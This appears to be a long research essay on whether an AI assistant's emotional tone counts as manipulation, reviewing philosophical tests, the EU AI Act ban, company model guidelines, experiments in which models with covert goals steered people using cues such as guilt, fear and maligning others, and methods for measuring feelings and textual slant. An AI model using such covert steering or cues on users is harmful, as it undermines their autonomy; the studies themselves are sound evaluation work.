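Everything an assistant writes has a tone, so an effect on feelings isn't wrong merely because style caused it. People often want such effects, for example when they ask for encouragement before an exam. People usually call influence *manipulation* when it is wrong but involves no force, though philosophers disagree about how to recognise it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) compares the main proposals.

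### Three tests

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the person affected doesn't notice or couldn't easily notice. This separates it from arguments and threats, which have to be in the open to work. Klenk objects that people can recognise manipulation and still be influenced by it. For example, an estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing to make the house smell like a home, and buyers who know why may still be charmed. Much harmless influence also goes unnoticed, because people make many decisions without conscious thought. Klenk also raises the moral worry that if exposing manipulation is enough to end it, the burden falls on potential victims to get better at spotting it.

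Robert Noggle's test for manipulation is whether the influencer is trying to get someone to make a mistake, which could be a false belief, an inappropriate desire or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. The test suits a study of style because it treats emotions as something a person can get wrong. Someone terrified of a harmless house spider is making a mistake, unlike someone afraid at the edge of a cliff.

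But the test requires an intention, which a language model may not have, and Klenk thinks that some manipulation is unintentional. For example, some websites automatically try several designs and keep whichever sells the most. If the winning design makes a subscription hard to cancel, the owner has manipulated customers without meaning to.

Klenk proposes a test of indifference, under which influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. For example, a fraudster who poses as a parent's child in distress writes whatever will get the money. The aim can also be a system's function, as when a recommender system picks videos because they hold people's attention. Klenk acknowledges that "revealing reasons" needs a more precise definition, and that generative AI could turn out to be inherently manipulative, in which case the label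 wouldn't help distinguish good uses from bad ones.

### Comfort, alarm and a tilt

Suppose a user whose father has just died asks how to register the death, and the assistant opens with a few words of sympathy. She can see that the words are kind, so little of their influence is hidden. Feeling comforted isn't a mistake either, unless the comfort depends on something false, such as an assurance that nobody could have noticed the illness sooner.

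The indifference test works less well in this case, because the assistant offers sympathy to console the user, not to reveal reasons. Taken literally, the test would count ordinary kindness as manipulation. It gives better results if it applies only to influence on how someone judges a topic. This user isn't making a judgment that the sympathy could distort.

An alarming tone about a real danger passes all three tests. If a whole household has headaches and the boiler is burning with a yellow flame, the assistant should urgently tell them to get outside, because they may be breathing carbon monoxide. The influence is open, the fear fits the danger, and the urgency helps convey that they need to act immediately. The same tone about a one-in-a-million risk would fail Noggle's test if someone had chosen it to frighten people, because their fear would be out of proportion to the risk.

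The hardest case is a model that writes "loom" and "drone" in most of its answers about wind farms but never mentions a preference. Whether this influence counts as hidden depends on what the user has to be unaware of, and Klenk thinks the hidden-influence test leaves that unclear. A resident can see the words in her own answer, but not that other users are getting the same slant, and she may not realise that the words affect her.

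Under Noggle's test, the tilt is not manipulation if nobody intended it. Even if a company chose the words to turn people against turbines, the tilt would be manipulation only if the company was also trying to produce a mistaken feeling. That is difficult to establish, because no fact determines how uneasy a person should feel about a turbine on a hill.

Under the indifference test, whether a tilt is manipulation depends on how the model acquired it. Klenk excludes purely accidental influence, so a habit that the model copied from its training texts would probably not count. But if users gave more thumbs-up ratings to answers with dramatic verbs, and the company trained the model on those ratings, the model would use "loom" because readers responded well to such words, much as the website kept the design that sold the most. Two models could write identical answers when only one of them is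 manipulative, so an experiment on readers can measure a tilt's effect but can't show on its own whether the tilt is manipulation in Klenk's sense.

### When people can see the influence

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much hiding a model's influence matters. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that labelled the model's manipulative tactics, highlighted the wording involved and disclosed the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's goal than those of people without the interface.

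Exposing the influence evidently removed much of it, but an estimated one-fifth or so remained, as the cookie example would lead one to expect. The interface also disclosed an incentive, and an adviser's incentive is a good reason to distrust the advice, whatever its style. An accidental tilt against wind farms has no incentive behind it, so a label that only pointed out the word "loom" might reduce the influence much less.

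### The EU's ban

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025 according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide to the bans. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the prohibition into four conditions, which must all hold:

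1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

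Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what the Act means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

An unintended tilt in style probably wouldn't meet the condition on techniques. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds, whereas readers can see the word "loom". However, the guidelines also cover influence when a person is unaware of how it works or how it affects her opinions, and a reader may well not know that a verb has affected her. Purposefully manipulative techniques are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that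 undermines their autonomy, and a tilt that arose by accident in training doesn't fit that definition.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the guidelines by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the ban can apply even if the provider didn't mean to manipulate anyone. It doesn't apply if the result was incidental and the provider took appropriate measures to prevent or reduce it. Emotional appeals are also allowed if they are transparent and the information is accurate, so the warning about carbon monoxide would not be banned.

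The conditions on behaviour and harm are much harder for a tilt to meet. If a resident feels worse about turbines but makes the same decisions, her behaviour has not been distorted. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argued that the draft law should cover the manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour, but the final ban refers only to behaviour.

The harm must also be significant, and either physical, psychological or financial. Relevant factors include its severity, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it builds up. Mild unease about a wind farm is far below that standard. If a tilt changed the result of a town's vote, landowners could lose years of rent, but a regulator would have to show a plausible causal link from the wording to the votes and from the votes to the loss. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. An unintended tilt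 against wind farms would therefore almost certainly be legal under Article 5.

### What companies ask of their models

Companies' own rules are broader because they apply to a model's answers whether or not anyone comes to harm. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude may appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

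The requirement that emotional appeals be accurate and relevant could cover an unintended tilt, because it applies to the appeal whatever the motive. The verb "loom" suggests a threat, so if it counts as an appeal to emotion, it is inaccurate when the turbines pose no threat. But one could reply that a single verb is too slight to be an appeal. The warning sign would be of little use, because a model can't disclose a tilt it hasn't detected.

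Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason also has problems. Klenk points out that people accept much of what others tell them without conscious deliberation, and that this doesn't make testimony manipulative. Conversely, charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without bypassing reason.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda. The December 2025 version includes psychological manipulation and selective emphasis among the ways of steering. A model with an accidental tilt has no agenda, so on a strict reading it doesn't break this rule. But OpenAI also wants its models to take an objective point of view by default, and a model with a steady slant against wind farms would fail to do that. It therefore seems fair to call the tilt a failure of objectivity rather than manipulation. Neither company sets a numerical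 limit on how slanted a model's wording may be.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

The most extensive test of manipulation by an AI model is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It includes nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covers public policy, finance and health.

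The researchers define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. They consider the attempt harmful in itself, even if it fails, and therefore measure two things. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and *efficacy* is how much people change. Each study had the same basic steps:

1. People gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they rated their support for a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements.
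2. Chance assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as turning them against the policy. With *explicit steering*, the model's instructions were to use specific manipulative cues. With *non-explicit steering*, it had only the goal, along with an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third group read cards with one-sided arguments and didn't talk to a model.
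3. People gave their view again.
4. They had two chances to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to consult an adviser, and they could give up part of their payment to make a donation, an investment or a purchase.

The charities, funds and supplements were invented. Participants believed their commitments were real and learned the truth afterwards.

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues. Two are plainly emotional. An appeal to guilt makes people feel that they have acted badly or that doing nothing would be wrong. An appeal to fear exaggerates or invents a danger, so an accurate warning about carbon monoxide would not count. A third cue, "othering and maligning", attributes bad qualities to an outside group or unfairly blames it, which is likely to stir up hostility. The other five are false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, making people doubt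 their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them.

### Results in three domains

The table gives odds ratios, the odds of each outcome after talking to the model divided by the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. Each cell lists explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

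| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became much stronger | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| View switched to the model's side | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

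In one example, 46% of people who had been on the other side of a policy question switched after talking to the model with non-explicit steering, compared with 31% of those who read the cards (odds ratio 1.83).

The model had the largest effects on views in finance and the smallest in health, where non-explicit steering was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views. This may be partly because the health cards were more persuasive. They were presented as focus group reviews, and 46% of people who had preferred the other supplement switched after reading them. People also found the model more repetitive and less helpful when it talked about health. The difference between the domains therefore isn't clear evidence that people are easier to manipulate about money than about health.

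Results also differed significantly between India and either the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, people in India were more likely to make commitments, although fewer of them became much firmer in their existing view. As in the petition experiments, changes in people's views predicted their actions poorly.

### More cues without more change

In the policy studies, another language model checked each of Gemini's responses for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Yet the two kinds of steering didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. About 49% of people switched sides with explicit steering, compared with 46% with non-explicit steering. Given the number of people, the true rate with explicit steering could be anywhere from 3 percentage points lower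 to 9 points higher than with non-explicit steering, so the extra cues may have had some effect.

Explicit steering worked significantly better on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health. But the researchers didn't count cues in those domains, so it is unclear how much the cues contributed.

Results varied by cue. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their views in the model's favour, while those whose conversations included maligning others or casting doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests. The model may also have appealed to guilt because people kept disagreeing.

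A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people invented dilemmas about purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts with others. In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to a neutral assistant, 42.3% after talking to one with a hidden goal, and 41.5% after talking to one that also had a list of psychological tactics. Adding the list made no detectable difference. Much of the hidden goal's influence may have come from the content of the advice, since an assistant with a hidden goal also recommends different things.

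A company can't assume that a model has less influence on people just because it uses fewer manipulative cues. Training a model never to appeal to guilt, for example, would make it try to manipulate people less often, but might not change how much it influences them. The training could still be worth doing if trying to manipulate someone is wrong in itself.

### What the evaluation leaves out

The ratings that Akbulut and colleagues call "beliefs" measure support for a policy, which is an attitude. The researchers also asked participants how enjoyable and helpful the chatbot was, but did not separately ask how they felt about the topic.

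Their measures of change were also coarse. A view counted as stronger only if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, and as switched only if it crossed the midpoint, so a person who went from 30 to 45 counted as unchanged. A style that shifted everyone by a point or two would barely affect the results.

Both versions of the model had a covert goal, which an assistant answering an ordinary question about wind farms normally lacks. The researchers also tested a model without a covert goal, whose only task was to help simulated users decide. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its responses, compared with 22.3% for non-explicit steering and 64.5% for explicit steering. The low rate is reassuring about those eight cues, since the models used more of them with simulated users than with real people.

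But a loaded verb isn't one of the eight, so the "loom" answer would probably count as non-manipulative. The automated judge also had trouble with subtle cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Better training might not fully solve this. Klenk argues that it's often impossible to tell from the words alone whether a message is manipulative, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

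## Measuring feelings in people

Researchers can measure the feelings that Google DeepMind's evaluation left out by asking people directly, inferring them from quick responses, recording physical reactions or observing behaviour. With any of these methods, researchers can mistake something else for a feeling about the topic.

They also differ in reliability. *Internal consistency* is how well the parts of a measure agree with one another in one sitting. *Retest reliability* is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Random error makes scores more spread out, which shrinks a standardised effect:

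observed effect = true effect × √reliability

A true effect of 0.2 would appear as about 0.19 on a measure with a reliability of .90, but as 0.15 on one with a reliability of .60. These reliabilities are realistic. In *Diversity Training With Robots*, an experiment on attitudes to robots, the questionnaires had internal consistencies of .72 to .90, and an implicit task had one of about .60.

### Asking people directly

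The *feeling thermometer* is a single question in which participants rate how they feel about something from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Pasek (2009) describes its use in the American National Election Studies, where interviewers ask people how they feel about politicians and others in the news. The question takes a few seconds to answer and works for almost any topic.

The feeling thermometer's main weakness is that people may report their overall attitude instead of a feeling. A resident who thinks wind farms are good for the climate might give them 75 even though the turbines make her uneasy. A rating of 50 could mean that she feels nothing or that she is torn. Earlier questions may also affect the answer, so it is safest to put the thermometer near the start. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (2023) examined this possibility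 for political questions.

The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the *semantic differential* in the 1950s. Participants mark a point between two opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". Researchers typically number the seven points from −3 to +3 and average the scores from several pairs. The choice of adjectives affects what the average measures. For example, "harmful" and "beneficial", one of the pairs in Xu and colleagues' search experiment, measures beliefs at least partly, rather than only feelings.

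Stephen Crites, Leandre Fabrigar and Richard Petty tried to solve this problem in *Measuring the Affective and Cognitive Properties of Attitudes* (1994) with separate scales for emotions, thoughts and overall evaluation. Rewritten for the wind farm, some of their items might look like this:

| Scale | Start of the sentence | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | "The turbines on the hills would make me feel…" | happy–annoyed, calm–tense, accepting–disgusted |
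| Cognitive | "The turbines on the hills would be…" | useful–useless, safe–unsafe, beneficial–harmful |
| Overall | "The turbines on the hills would be…" | good–bad, desirable–undesirable |

Researchers average the items within each scale. If readers of the "loom" answer scored lower than readers of the "rise" answer on the emotional scale but not on the cognitive one, that would be encouraging but not conclusive evidence of affective influence. "Safe" sums up many beliefs, so a reader could come to expect more noise without changing her rating.

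Psychologists also disagree about whether feelings help explain attitudes once beliefs have been measured well. *Beliefs Affect Intention and Behavior* (2015) describes the dispute. Fishbein and Middlestadt argued that if researchers measure beliefs as their theory prescribes, other factors "will explain little, if any, variance" in attitudes. Crites and colleagues are among those who disagree. This matters here because researchers can mistake a change in an unmeasured belief for affective influence.

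Research on how accurately people report their emotional responses is rather limited, according to *Measuring Emotional Response* (2015), which compared sliders with the usual row of buttons for rating reactions to news stories. Mood is even harder to check, because when a person gives two different answers, the question may be unreliable or their mood may have changed. Vanhasbroeck (2024) dealt with this by comparing rating scales in a laboratory, where researchers can control the events that affect people's moods.

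### The Implicit Association Test

Researchers use implicit tasks partly because people may be unwilling to report a feeling or may talk themselves into a more reasonable one. The best-known is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, the two-key sorting task from the conditioning experiments. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe the standard version, which has seven blocks. A test of wind farms against solar farms could go as follows:

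1. Participants practise sorting pictures of wind farms and solar farms, and then pleasant and unpleasant words.
2. In two combined blocks, wind farms share a key with pleasant words, and solar farms share the other key with unpleasant words.
3. Participants practise with the two kinds of farm on opposite keys.
4. In two more combined blocks, wind farms share a key with unpleasant words and solar farms with pleasant ones.

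The score, called *D*, is in outline:

D = (average time with wind farms and unpleasant words together − average time with wind farms and pleasant words together) ÷ standard deviation of the times in both tasks

D runs from −2 to +2. If the averages were 860 and 780 milliseconds and the standard deviation was 320, D would be 80 ÷ 320 = 0.25, a slight preference for wind farms over solar farms. Researchers discard responses that took more than 10 seconds. They also exclude anyone who responded in under 300 milliseconds more than 10% of the time, since such people are usually just pressing keys. The test took about five and a half minutes in *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth*.

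The score is relative, so it would also rise if people came to like solar farms less. A *single-category* version avoids this by leaving out the second topic. *Constructing college students’ musical cultural identity and self-confidence under cross-regional cultural integration* used this version to measure attitudes to hometown music and reported an internal consistency of .78.

A more serious limitation for research on assistants is that the IAT doesn't work for unfamiliar categories. People sort unfamiliar things slowly, which can make those things look disliked. Participants would need training on a term such as "agrivoltaics" before the test, and the training would teach them more about it. The IAT is therefore hardest to use on new topics, where an assistant's style may have the most influence.

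People also tend to score more extremely on their first IAT than on their second. If researchers tested residents before and after they read an answer, their scores could drift towards zero even if the answer had no effect. A control group that takes the test twice without reading the answer would reveal this drift.

### Priming and misattribution

Hauser and Schwarz used *evaluative priming* to study words such as "cause". To measure feelings about wind farms, researchers would briefly show a participant a picture of a turbine, then ask them to classify a word such as "happiness" as positive or negative. They would subtract the average response time for positive words from the average for negative words, and compare the result with the same difference after a neutral picture. A larger difference after the turbine suggests that the person likes turbines.

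As in those experiments, the score may not separate feelings from expectations. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) also point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* that the IAT is typically more reliable than most other implicit tasks.

In the *Affect Misattribution Procedure*, a participant briefly sees a picture of a turbine and then an unfamiliar symbol, such as a Chinese character. She judges whether the symbol is pleasant and tries to ignore the picture. The idea is that any feeling about the turbine will influence her judgment of the symbol. If she calls 60% of symbols pleasant after turbines and 52% after neutral pictures, her score is the difference, 0.08. The task takes about three minutes, according to *Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP)*, a page from Millisecond, which sells software for it.

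Hughes, Cummins and Hussey (2023) found in *Effects on the Affect Misattribution Procedure are strongly moderated by influence awareness* that the effect was larger when people reported that the picture had influenced their answer. The difference was large in *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults*, a small study of 27 people. When participants said that a picture shown for 350 milliseconds had influenced them, they called 94% of symbols pleasant after positive pictures and 3% after negative ones. When they reported no influence, the figures were 82% and 74%.

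If people are knowingly rating the picture, the task is only an indirect way of asking how they feel about it. But their awareness of the picture's influence may result from the effect instead of causing it. A person who calls a symbol pleasant after seeing a pleasant picture may infer from the match that the picture influenced her. Later experiments support this explanation, because the same pattern appeared when people judged whether someone else had been influenced, and when the picture came only after the response.

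It's also unclear how much feeling the task involves. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* proposes that people simplify the task to "Is it pleasant, yes or no?" and use the picture to answer. Slightly changing the response options eliminated the effect in one experiment and reversed it in two others, which is hard to explain if people's feelings about the picture simply carry over to their answers. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure* (Blaison, Imhoff and colleagues, 2012) likewise found evidence of processes that don't involve emotion.

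There is some evidence on the other side. *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing* describes an experiment with this task in which pictures of faces that people couldn't consciously recognise set off responses in their facial muscles. In *Watch the target!*, Eder and Deutsch (2015) led people to believe that the symbols were real words with a correct answer. The effect shrank but didn't disappear, so it isn't only due to people having no reason to judge the symbol. Still, a picture of a turbine is probably much less emotional than one of a face.

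### What a change in an implicit score means

Implicit scores are less stable over time than questionnaire answers. Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, found an average correlation over time of .54 for implicit measures and .75 for matching explicit ones, although the two kinds had similar internal consistency. Greenwald and colleagues report an average retest reliability of .50 for the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and an internal consistency of .80. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) describe this combination of higher internal consistency and lower retest reliability as common. It suggests that a score partly reflects a real but temporary state of the person.

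Defenders of the IAT have good replies to criticism of its retest reliability. *Implicit attitude measures*, which tested people four times at two-week intervals, found better stability after correcting for measurement error. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, accepts that retest reliability is modest but considers it misleading to compare the IAT with tests for intelligence or depression. Greenwald and colleagues compare the IAT to a blood pressure reading, which doctors repeat before they rely on it. The average of eight IATs had a retest reliability of .89. They agree that a single test can't diagnose an individual, but they consider it adequate for comparing groups, which is all an experiment on style needs to do.

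Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies that tried to change implicit scores, with 87,418 participants in total. Several kinds of procedure changed the scores, with average effects below 0.30. The effects on explicit measures were generally smaller, and most effects on behaviour were trivial. The researchers also found no evidence that changes in implicit scores caused the changes in explicit measures or behaviour. One possibility they raise is that quick associations are like scars, left by whatever a person's surroundings often pair together, and have little effect on what the person does.

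Two of the results bear directly on style. Procedures that directly strengthened or weakened an association changed implicit scores by a little over 0.2, so these scores seem sensitive to pairings. Procedures that put people in a good or bad emotional state had no detectable effect. This could be an advantage, since a measure unaffected by mood would help distinguish Anna, who now likes the turbines more, from Ben, who is just cheerful. But it could also mean that implicit tasks don't capture much feeling.

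There are several reasons not to dismiss implicit measures on this evidence. Only 63 studies could be used to analyse whether implicit scores led to changes in behaviour, and many studies measured behaviour with a single act, which is unreliable. Random error in the implicit tasks could also have hidden a real connection. Gawronski (2019), in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, adds that a difference between implicit and explicit measures doesn't mean much unless both are about the same thing. For example, timed reactions to pictures of turbines could differ from answers to a question about energy subsidies simply because people feel differently about turbines and subsidies.

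The meta-analysis also left out studies in which people formed attitudes to something new. Forscher and colleagues mention one in which people read about unfamiliar policy proposals randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. Changes in implicit attitudes explained the effect on explicit attitudes, both immediately and five days later. A quick reaction may therefore matter more when someone first hears about a topic.

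An implicit score isn't a direct measure of hidden feelings. Gawronski sees no evidence that people are unaware of the mental contents behind their implicit scores. People have little reason to lie about an ordinary topic such as wind farms, so asking them is probably the better main measure.

### Bodily reactions and behaviour

Electrodes on the face can detect tiny movements of the muscles used to smile and frown, which gives a rough measure of valence from moment to moment. But people also frown when they concentrate, so a difficult sentence can produce the same reading as an unpleasant one. *Skin conductance*, a measure of slight changes in sweating, shows how aroused a person is but not whether she is delighted or alarmed. Neither measure identifies what the reaction is about. Both usually require equipment and a visit to a laboratory, which makes it expensive to test the many people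 needed to detect a small effect.

Software that reads facial expressions from a camera is cheaper but may miss real changes. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* (2023) found that a procedure designed to change people's emotions had no effect on the valence scores from such software. It recommends checking the effect of these procedures by asking people how they feel.

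Behaviour has the advantage of mattering in itself, but it usually has many causes:

- *Choices and donations.* A resident might sign a petition against the wind farm because she dislikes turbines, expects noise or wants to please a neighbour. Real donations also cost the researchers money, while imaginary ones may mean little.
- *Time spent.* Researchers can record how long people look at further material about turbines. Both fascination and worry could make them stay longer.
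- *Words used later.* Researchers can ask people to describe the plan to a friend and score the description with the pleasantness ratings by Warriner and colleagues. They should leave out words that appeared in the answer, because someone who repeats "loom" may only be remembering it.

Asking people what they intend to do is cheaper, but it measures something different again. The marketing researcher Gordon Bruner distinguishes asking people to evaluate an action from asking how likely they are to take it. A resident may think signing a petition would be good but have no plan to sign it.

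### When participants guess the purpose

Someone who reads a gloomy answer about turbines and then rates them may guess what the researchers expect. She might give a lower rating to be helpful, or a higher one to show that she can't be swayed by wording. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose *demand characteristics*. They are a particular problem for research on style, because an obvious difference in wording is more likely to affect people but also easier to notice.

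Participants who know a study's hypothesis may bias its results less than researchers once feared, at least online. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some participants the hypothesis in three preregistered experiments, which involved dividing money, judging a moral dilemma and changing attitudes to a group. This changed what people thought the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. However, a bias of one or two points on a feeling thermometer would be hard to detect, and the effect of an assistant's style could be just as small.

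The simplest precaution is to show each person only one version of the answer, so that no one can compare "rise" with "loom". Researchers can also add *filler topics*. If participants read answers about school uniforms and sleep as well as wind farms, and then rate all three topics, wind farms stand out less. The extra ratings also help rule out mood as an explanation.

A *seemingly unrelated second survey* hides the connection better. Participants finish the reading task and then start what looks like another research team's survey about local issues, with one question about wind farms among many. This involves deception, so researchers need ethical approval and have to explain the study to participants afterwards. The method also doesn't work if the second survey opens with questions about the first.

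*Delayed measurement* means asking again after a day or a week, when most people will have forgotten the exact wording and any change in mood has probably passed. But a real change in feelings may also have faded by then, so a difference that disappears after a week doesn't show that the first result was due to guessing. Some people also won't return, which can make the groups less comparable.

Having people rate their feelings on a questionnaire beforehand makes a small change much easier to detect. In the studies that Forscher and colleagues combined, scores before and after a procedure correlated at .74 for explicit measures and only .35 for implicit ones. An earlier questionnaire rating therefore accounts for about 55% of the variation in later ratings, compared with 12% for an implicit score. But asking about wind farms just before showing an answer about wind farms creates a similar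 difficulty, because it reveals the study's purpose. Researchers could ask the question a week earlier, among questions on a dozen other topics.

### Choosing a short set of measures

| Instrument | Mainly measures | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer for the topic | Topic feeling | Belief, mood |
| Semantic differential | Topic feeling or belief, depending on the adjectives | Mood |
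| Emotional scale (Crites and colleagues) | Topic feeling | Mood, if people forget what the question is about |
| Cognitive scale (Crites and colleagues) | Belief | Topic feeling |
| Questions about specific facts | Belief | Guessing, memory |
| "How do you feel right now?" | Mood | Events outside the study |
| "How likeable was the assistant?" | Liking for the assistant | Mood, agreement with the answer |
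| Implicit Association Test | Topic feeling, indirectly | Belief, familiarity, skill at the task |
| Evaluative priming | Topic feeling, indirectly | Expectations about words |
| Affect Misattribution Procedure | Topic feeling, indirectly | Deliberate rating of the picture |
| Facial muscle activity | Momentary feeling about anything, including the assistant | Concentration |
| Skin conductance | Arousal, which can be part of a mood or a topic feeling | Surprise, effort |
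| Donations, choices and time spent | None of the four on its own | Belief, topic feeling, habit, cost |
| Words used later | Topic feeling and belief together | Memory of the answer's wording |

For the wind farm, a practical questionnaire would have six parts:

1. Thermometer ratings of wind farms and four unrelated topics, in random order.
2. Separate ratings of how pleased, calm, uneasy and disgusted the turbines would make the person feel. Unlike a scale from "calm" to "tense", separate ratings can record mixed feelings.
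3. One question about current mood.
4. One factual question about each of the answer's five claims, and another about whether the wind farm has problems that the answer didn't mention. The last question would help to detect readers who took the wording as a hint.
5. One rating of how likeable the assistant was.
6. Open questions about what the person noticed in the wording and what she thought the study was about.

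Participants rate their feelings about the topic first because questions about noise and rent could prompt them to base those ratings on facts. Asking about mood first could also keep them from attributing their mood to the topic, as they would in ordinary use. However, people might adjust their factual answers to match the feelings they have just reported. Researchers could check for this by giving a random half of the participants the factual questions first.

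Researchers should repeat the first four parts a week later, ideally in a survey that looks unrelated. An implicit task is worth the extra minutes mainly when the research question is about quick reactions, such as how people react to reading that wind power "spares a region choking smoke" compared with reading that it "gives it fresher air".

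## Measuring emotional slant in a model's text

Experiments with readers are too slow to repeat for every model and topic. Software can score thousands of answers in a few hours, so it is the practical way to measure how often a model's wording is slanted, and how strongly. The scores don't measure how much the wording affects readers' feelings.

### Valence towards the topic

An answer's *emotional slant* is the valence it directs at its topic. *Sentiment analysis* usually measures something else, whether the text as a whole is positive, negative or neutral. For example, "The turbines ended years of miserable, dangerous power cuts" favours the turbines despite containing several unpleasant words. The tone of "Luckily, these lovely hills are still free of turbines" is cheerful, but the sentence goes against them.

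### Counting emotional words

A program with a word list looks up each word of a text and combines the results. With the ratings by Warriner and colleagues, it would average the pleasantness ratings of the words in the text that are on the list. Other programs count positive and negative words. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* uses a score of this kind, the percentage of positive words in people's writing minus the percentage of negative ones. A text with 5% positive words and 2% negative words would score 3.

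Suppose a list counts forms of "kill" and "die" as negative, and no other word in the two wind farm answers as emotional:

- The "rise" answer has 57 words and uses "kill" twice, so its score is (0 − 2) ÷ 57 = −3.5%.
- The "loom" answer has 58 words, including one "kill" and one "dies", so its score is (0 − 2) ÷ 58 = −3.4%.

By this measure, the "rise" answer is very slightly more negative than the other. A longer list that included "loom" and "drone" would work better, but the program would still count "dies", which describes the wind, and "kill", which describes cats. *Do fossil fuel firms reframe online climate and sustainability communication?* acknowledges that word lists can miss a text's true meaning and small changes in wording. A study of style needs to detect those small changes.

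### Classifiers with a target

A *target-directed sentiment classifier* takes a piece of text and a named target, such as "turbines", and labels the text as positive, negative or neutral towards that target. Researchers can run it on every sentence that mentions the turbines and calculate:

slant = (positive sentences − negative sentences) ÷ all sentences about the target

An answer with one neutral and two negative sentences about turbines would score −0.67, however it describes cats.

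These classifiers make many mistakes. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* tested two of them on Canadian tweets about public health measures. The one better at finding opposition, a language model, caught an estimated 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures and wrongly flagged 16% of the rest. If 50 of 1,000 sentences were really negative, a classifier this accurate would catch about 32 of them and wrongly flag 152 others. It would also understate differences between models. Each extra percentage point of truly negative sentences would raise the measured rate by 0.63 − 0.16 = 0.47 points, so a 10-point gap between two models would look like a gap of about 5.

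People also find the task hard. The five people who labelled the tweets agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What a verb implies

A *connotation frame* records what a verb implies about its subject and its object, such as whether the writer seems to approve of each and whether each gains or suffers. In "The company fleeced the landowners", the verb implies that the company is guilty and the landowners were wronged, although neither noun is unpleasant. To score a text this way, researchers find each verb, identify its subject and object, and look up or estimate the implied view of each on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

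Here is one way to score the wind farm answers, treating the nouns "hum" and "drone" like the verbs:

| Words | What they describe | "Rise" answer | "Loom" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| rise / loom | Turbines | 0 | −1 |
| hum / drone | Turbines | 0 | −1 |
| kill / cut down | Turbine blades | −1 | −1 |
| earn / pocket | Landowners | +1 | −1 |
| rests / dies | Wind | 0 | −1 |

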